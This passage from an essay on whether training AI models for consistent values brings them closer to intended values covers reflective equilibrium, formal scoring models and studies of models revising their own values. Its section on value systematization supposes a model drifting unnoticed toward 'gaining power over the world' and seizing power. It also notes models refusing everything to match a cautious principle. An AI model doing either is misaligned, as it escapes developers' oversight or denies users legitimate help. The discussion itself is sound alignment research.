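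*Self-CTRL* (2026) tests part of this idea. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model's stated principles agree with its behavior by changing the statements, the behavior or both. All three versions increased agreement, including on principles that the training didn't cover. When behavior could change, the researchers had to add ordinary instruction data to stop the model from refusing everything, since blanket refusal is an easy way to match a cautious principle. Greater agreement also doesn't show whether the statements or the behavior should have changed, because a model that behaves badly can become consistent by lowering its stated standards.

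No study has trained two copies of a model on the same values, one using only principles and the other only verdicts, and then compared their answers to a set of logically connected questions. Most existing tests measure blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong. They provide little evidence about questions that divide annotators or on which two good principles conflict.

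The trading world would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could write a charter with two clauses that sometimes conflict, then train one group of models on documents about the charter and another on decisions that follow a hidden rule for resolving the conflict. If the document group resolved new conflicts differently from one training run to the next, the charter would not determine the outcome, which would depend on chance. If the decision group applied the hidden rule to unfamiliar cases, those models would have learned an unwritten principle from verdicts.

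## Does consistency bring a model closer to the intended values?

If the intended values are consistent, a model that contradicts itself must depart from them somewhere, but removing the contradiction can still make its judgments worse. Suppose two of the three contradictory poem judgments are right by the developer's standards and one is wrong. Reversing the wrong one makes all three right, while reversing either of the others leaves only one right. Reversing one at random would leave about 1.7 right on average. Whenever exactly one judgment in a contradictory set is wrong and training reverses one, the number of right judgments rises on average only if training reverses the wrong one more than half the time.

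This would be true even if the order of training examples made no difference to the result. With path dependence, that order may also determine which judgment changes, and it usually has nothing to do with which judgment is wrong.

### Correcting principles and judgments together

Reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971, gives some reason to expect repairs to be better than random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with moral judgments, often about particular cases, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible after considering the arguments, and continues until the principles and judgments agree. Someone with the poem judgments might notice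 that the ban on falsehood also forbids a small lie to keep a surprise party secret, and conclude that the ban was too broad. Considering more cases makes it easier to tell which judgment is mistaken.

Rawls wanted people to begin with "considered" judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also proposed discarding judgments that people hold with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to this proposal. Someone with far-right views may be only weakly drawn to equality, and discarding low-confidence judgments would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. The faster version of ICM has a similar risk, because it settles conflicts in favor of the label the model is most confident about. Careful reflection doesn't guarantee good judgments either, since the order of cases affected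 philosophers' judgments even after Schwitzgebel and Cushman told them to pause and reflect.

Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow kind fits principles to a person's initial judgments, with only minor changes to those judgments. The wide kind also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology. Daniels required these theories to have some support independent of the judgments they are meant to back up. A developer could easily break this rule by relying on a model's agreement, after reflection, with the constitution it was trained on, which is weak evidence that the constitution is right.

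*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) applies the wide method to language models. Brophy argues that Constitutional AI resembles this method because the model repeatedly criticizes and revises its answers in light of principles. But the answers change to fit the constitution, which stays fixed. Developers do rewrite their constitutions between models, as Anthropic has, but training has no regular way for surprising verdicts to change the principles.

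Qiu and colleagues present their account of coherence as a formal version of reflective equilibrium and link coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. The link is most plausible for factual claims, because a false one tends to conflict with many true ones, whereas a mistaken moral view may be consistent with everything else a model has read.

### The practical costs of contradiction

Consistency could be useful even if it didn't improve a model's values. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to switch to a supplier it prefers. A broker can charge it a dollar each time to switch from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, leaving it with its original supplier and three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. A person would probably notice after a round or two, but a language model that starts each conversation with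 no memory of the last might not.

A user could also exploit contradictory moral judgments by choosing the order of the questions. In the table-saw example, the user could get the assistant to agree first that it should respect the user's choice, and then that this rules out unrequested warnings, before asking for the steps. Unlike the money pump, which needs only circular preferences, this trick relies on path dependence and on the assistant keeping to its earlier answers, as List's agent does.

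Unclear values are also a problem. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Value systematization* that people who follow several moral rules often have no procedure for cases where two rules clash, so working out what the rules require is slow and hard. An assistant without such a procedure may behave unpredictably.

These arguments support any consistent set of values over a contradictory one, but they don't help choose between consistent sets. An agent that always prefers the most expensive supplier is safe from the money pump but still wastes its owner's money. A consistent mistake should show up in every related answer, so a developer can find it with fewer tests, but it also does harm in all those answers until somebody finds it.

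### Scoring an equilibrium

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a formal model that a computer can run. An agent has a set of judgments and a set of principles, and the model scores the pair on three properties:

- **Account (A):** how closely the judgments match what the principles imply.
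- **Systematicity (S):** how few principles the agent needs, relative to how much they imply.
- **Faithfulness (F):** how far the agent has kept its starting judgments.

Each score is 1 − x², where x measures the shortfall. For faithfulness, x is the number of starting judgments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of questions. For systematicity, x is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of propositions they imply. In their main examples, the total is

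Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

We can make the abstract example concrete. An assistant starts with five verdicts, and two broad principles are available, "kindness comes first" and "honesty comes first". The table shows what each principle implies.

| Should the assistant… | Starting verdict | Kindness first | Honesty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| soften criticism for an upset user? | Yes | Yes | No view |
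| praise a beginner's bad poem? | Yes | Yes | No |
| point out a dangerous mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| volunteer a grim prognosis? | Yes | No | Yes |
| admit its own errors? | Yes | No view | Yes |

The five verdicts are consistent with each other, and together they rule out both principles. Yet adopting either principle scores higher than keeping the verdicts. Either principle, with the judgments that follow from it, gets full marks for account and systematicity and 0.92 for faithfulness, for a total of 0.99. Keeping all five verdicts requires five separate principles, which lowers systematicity to 0.67 and the total to 0.82.

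The agent alternates between choosing the best principles for its current judgments and choosing the best judgments for its current principles, breaking ties at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, translated into this example, the assistant first adopts "honesty comes first" and a separate principle about softening criticism, which reverses only its verdict on the poem. It next drops the extra principle for simplicity, and then drops its verdict on softening criticism. An equally good first step would have led it to put kindness first, so whether the assistant praises the poem depends on a random choice at the start.

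Unlike List's agent, this one can start with consistent judgments and still reach conclusions on one path that contradict those it reaches on another, because it reverses judgments to simplify its principles as well as when logic requires it. A developer who wants more than consistency from a model's values can therefore reintroduce path dependence, even if the model's initial judgments were consistent.

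The result also depends on how much weight faithfulness gets relative to systematicity. If the principles have to imply exactly the judgments the agent holds, a single principle scores best as long as faithfulness counts less than a third as much as systematicity. Above that, a pair of principles that overturns one verdict scores best. The agent keeps all five verdicts only if faithfulness counts more than 15 times as much as systematicity. Some philosophers think reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they leave open how to choose them.

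### How much the starting judgments matter

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during the search, so the search always stops. It reached the highest possible score 95% of the time from 500 random starting points, and 88% of the time with randomly varied weights. Real reflection may be less orderly, because a person has no fixed scoring rule. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* suggests that someone might reach different equilibria depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or might keep changing positions forever.

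A high score doesn't show that the values are good. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that the search can reach any best-scoring state from some starting point. The proof starts the agent with the judgments of that state. So if a cruel set of values is systematic enough to be an equilibrium, an agent that begins with those values can reflect on them and keep them.

Later simulations of the same model tested whether agents who start in different places end up agreeing. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical connections among seven propositions, with two random starting points for each. About half of the runs reached a full equilibrium, in which the score is as high as possible and the principles imply exactly the judgments. Of the starting points that could lead to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. But when two agents with different starting points each had only one possible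 result, those results matched only 27% of the time.

Reflection made agents more compatible. The share of pairs whose judgments could all be true together rose from 7% to 31%. This increase overstates the movement towards agreement, because some of it comes from agents removing their own contradictions, and an agent that contradicts itself can't be compatible with any other. A measure that compared the agents' judgments one by one rose only slightly.

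A further test ran the simulation from every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of connections. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, and these contained only 22 different sets of judgments. Reflection therefore rules out most sets of judgments. But it didn't settle any question across all the starting points, because in all 30 cases every proposition appeared in at least one final set and its negation appeared in another.

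Most of this disagreement comes from what the agents believed at the start, not from path dependence in List's sense. The model compares whole sets of judgments at each step instead of taking propositions one at a time, so a single starting point can lead to different results only when there are ties. Shuffling the training data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because two developers with different annotators could follow the same procedure in the same order and get different values.

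Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. In their model, every agent reaches an equilibrium, but a community rarely settles on a small number of them. Brophy replies to worries of this kind that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with other knowledge. This would help eliminate some equilibria. But it doesn't help us choose between kindness and honesty in the example, where the scores are equal, and it gives even more weight to simplicity, which overturned the assistant's verdicts.

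The simulations also have no intended values to check the results against. The ICM labels for Nigeria did have an outside check, and the more coherent set of labels was much less accurate.

### When a simpler value replaces the old ones

Ngo worries about value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarianism is the clearest human example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. The new value is clearer than the old ones but overturns some of them, so someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may start lying whenever it is useful.

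The process balances simplicity against the preservation of existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. Simplicity and conservatism correspond closely to systematicity and faithfulness in the formal model. An assistant might learn during training to value emotional connections with users and appearing trustworthy, and then systematize the two as "gaining influence over humans". Curiosity and a liking for new tools might become "gaining power over the world". The process can also turn out well. For example, obedience and ordinary morality can become a wish to do what people would want under ideal conditions.

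Developers might not notice the change, because the old and new values recommend the same behavior in familiar situations. The danger comes in new situations, where a model might be able to seize power. Before systematization, a model's many separate values offer some protection against extreme misbehavior, since it would conflict with several of them.

Training can push a model both towards and away from systematizing its values. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions that generalize, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalizing large weights. But training also changes a network gradually, which helps to preserve what it has already learned. Ngo expects AI systems to systematize their values less than people do, because they have more capacity and so less need for simplicity. Values can also become narrower. If a model values acquiring resources and is then trained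 only on tasks where money is the sole resource, it may end up caring only about money. Ngo accepts that all of this is speculative.

One commenter on the post asked why a taste for simplicity should override everything else an agent cares about, given that the simplest set of values is no values at all. The same commenter argued that a broad goal can remain a means to a narrow one. For example, someone who loves two friends may work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everybody. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can settle each clash between its values by adding an exception, much as chess players learn exceptions to the rules of thumb they started with.

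The last suggestion has the advantage of keeping a model close to its existing judgments. But the list of exceptions grows case by case, like legal precedent, so its content can depend on which cases came up first. A single broad principle would give the same answers whatever order the cases came in, but it may depart from the original judgments. When a model's values conflict, a developer may therefore have to accept either some dependence on order or some departure from those judgments.

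Systematization would be just as worrying without path dependence. If every copy of a model came to value "gaining influence over humans", the result would be stable but wrong. Path dependence would make the outcome harder to predict, because two copies with the same behavior could adopt different broad values.

Training for consistency doesn't have to cause systematization, since a model can hold many separate values without contradiction. Coherence maximization may encourage systematization more strongly, though no experiment has tested this. It rewards labels that predict one another, and labels that follow from one simple principle are easy to predict.

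### Models that revise their own values

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, in nine runs each. It listed the values in each final prompt and measured the overlap between pairs of lists as the number of values on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.587 for two runs of the same model and 0.476 for runs of different models. For lists of equal length, this means that the two lists share about 74% and 64% of their values, respectively.

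The difference is modest but far too large to be due to chance, so the values a model ends up with depend partly on which model it is. Runs of the same model still differed on about a quarter of their values. Two prompts can also mention the same values but rank them differently, so the overlap doesn't show how often the models would agree about a case.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different statements of values and measured their performance on programming tasks. When the agents could rewrite their values at every iteration, the spread in performance shrank to roughly a third. Agents that started with "openness", one of the better-performing values, did worse than when their values were fixed, and those that started with "conservation" did better. The smaller spread doesn't show that the agents' values converged, because agents with different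 values can write equally good programs.

Reasoning may shift a model's values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning moved the models towards self-enhancement (values such as power and achievement) and conservation (values such as security and tradition). The paper's examples include GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, which are now very old, so newer models may behave differently. If the pattern holds, a developer can't assume that asking a model to think harder about its values only removes mistakes.

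None of these experiments compared the final values with a set that the developers intended.

### Leaving some conflicts open

Perhaps a developer shouldn't try to resolve every conflict, because the intended values may be plural or incomplete. Users disagree about how to weigh kindness against honesty, and a developer may have no settled view. Baum and Slavkovik note that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one against the other. Their examples are dignity against truth and privacy against the free flow of information.

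A model can leave a conflict between values open and still be consistent. It can hold that kindness and honesty both matter without holding that either always comes first. Its values are then incomplete, like the judgments of a group that decides nothing without a supermajority. This position therefore supports gaps in a model's values, but not contradictions like the one about the poem. It also counts against methods that fill every gap, as the ones Canavan and colleagues tested did.

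The case for leaving gaps rests on values being plural, which is true whatever the order, but path dependence can help a developer find the gaps. If two reasonable orders lead to opposite verdicts, the developer's principles and examples probably don't settle the question. If the orders agree, that doesn't show the question is settled, because every order could lead to the same mistake.

Some questions may be for individual users to decide. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's condition that each person has the final say over certain matters. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their phone to block images of it, even if most people disagree, and averaging everyone's views would take that decision away from them. Sen also showed that this condition can't always be met alongside other reasonable requirements on group decisions, so a developer still has to decide which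 matters are personal. It is easier to defend letting users decide what appears on their own screens than letting them decide what an assistant tells them about other people.

A model also has to act. It can explain both sides of a question about honesty, but its answer about the table saw either contains a warning or doesn't. Baum and Slavkovik mention several options for cases where no action seems permissible, such as choosing the least objectionable action, asking a person, or postponing the decision. Asking a person works for rare and serious cases, but a model that did it constantly would be of little use.

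Another option is to weigh the competing moral views by how likely each is to be right. For every action, the developer multiplies each view's rating by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the developer gives a 0.7 probability to the view that the assistant should respect the user's wish for no warning, and 0.3 to the view that it should prevent injuries. If the first view rates the warning at −1 and the second rates it at +5, the total is +0.8, and the assistant should add the warning. If the second view rates it at only +2, the total is −0.1, and the assistant should leave it out. The assistant can act without deciding which view is right, but somebody has to decide how overriding the user's choice under one view compares with an injury under the other.

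Baum and Slavkovik make the same point about asking the public. A developer can't avoid taking a moral position by collecting and combining people's judgments, because the developer still chooses whose judgments count, how to measure them, and which procedure combines them. Each choice can change what the model learns, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers should state these choices openly so that others can challenge them.
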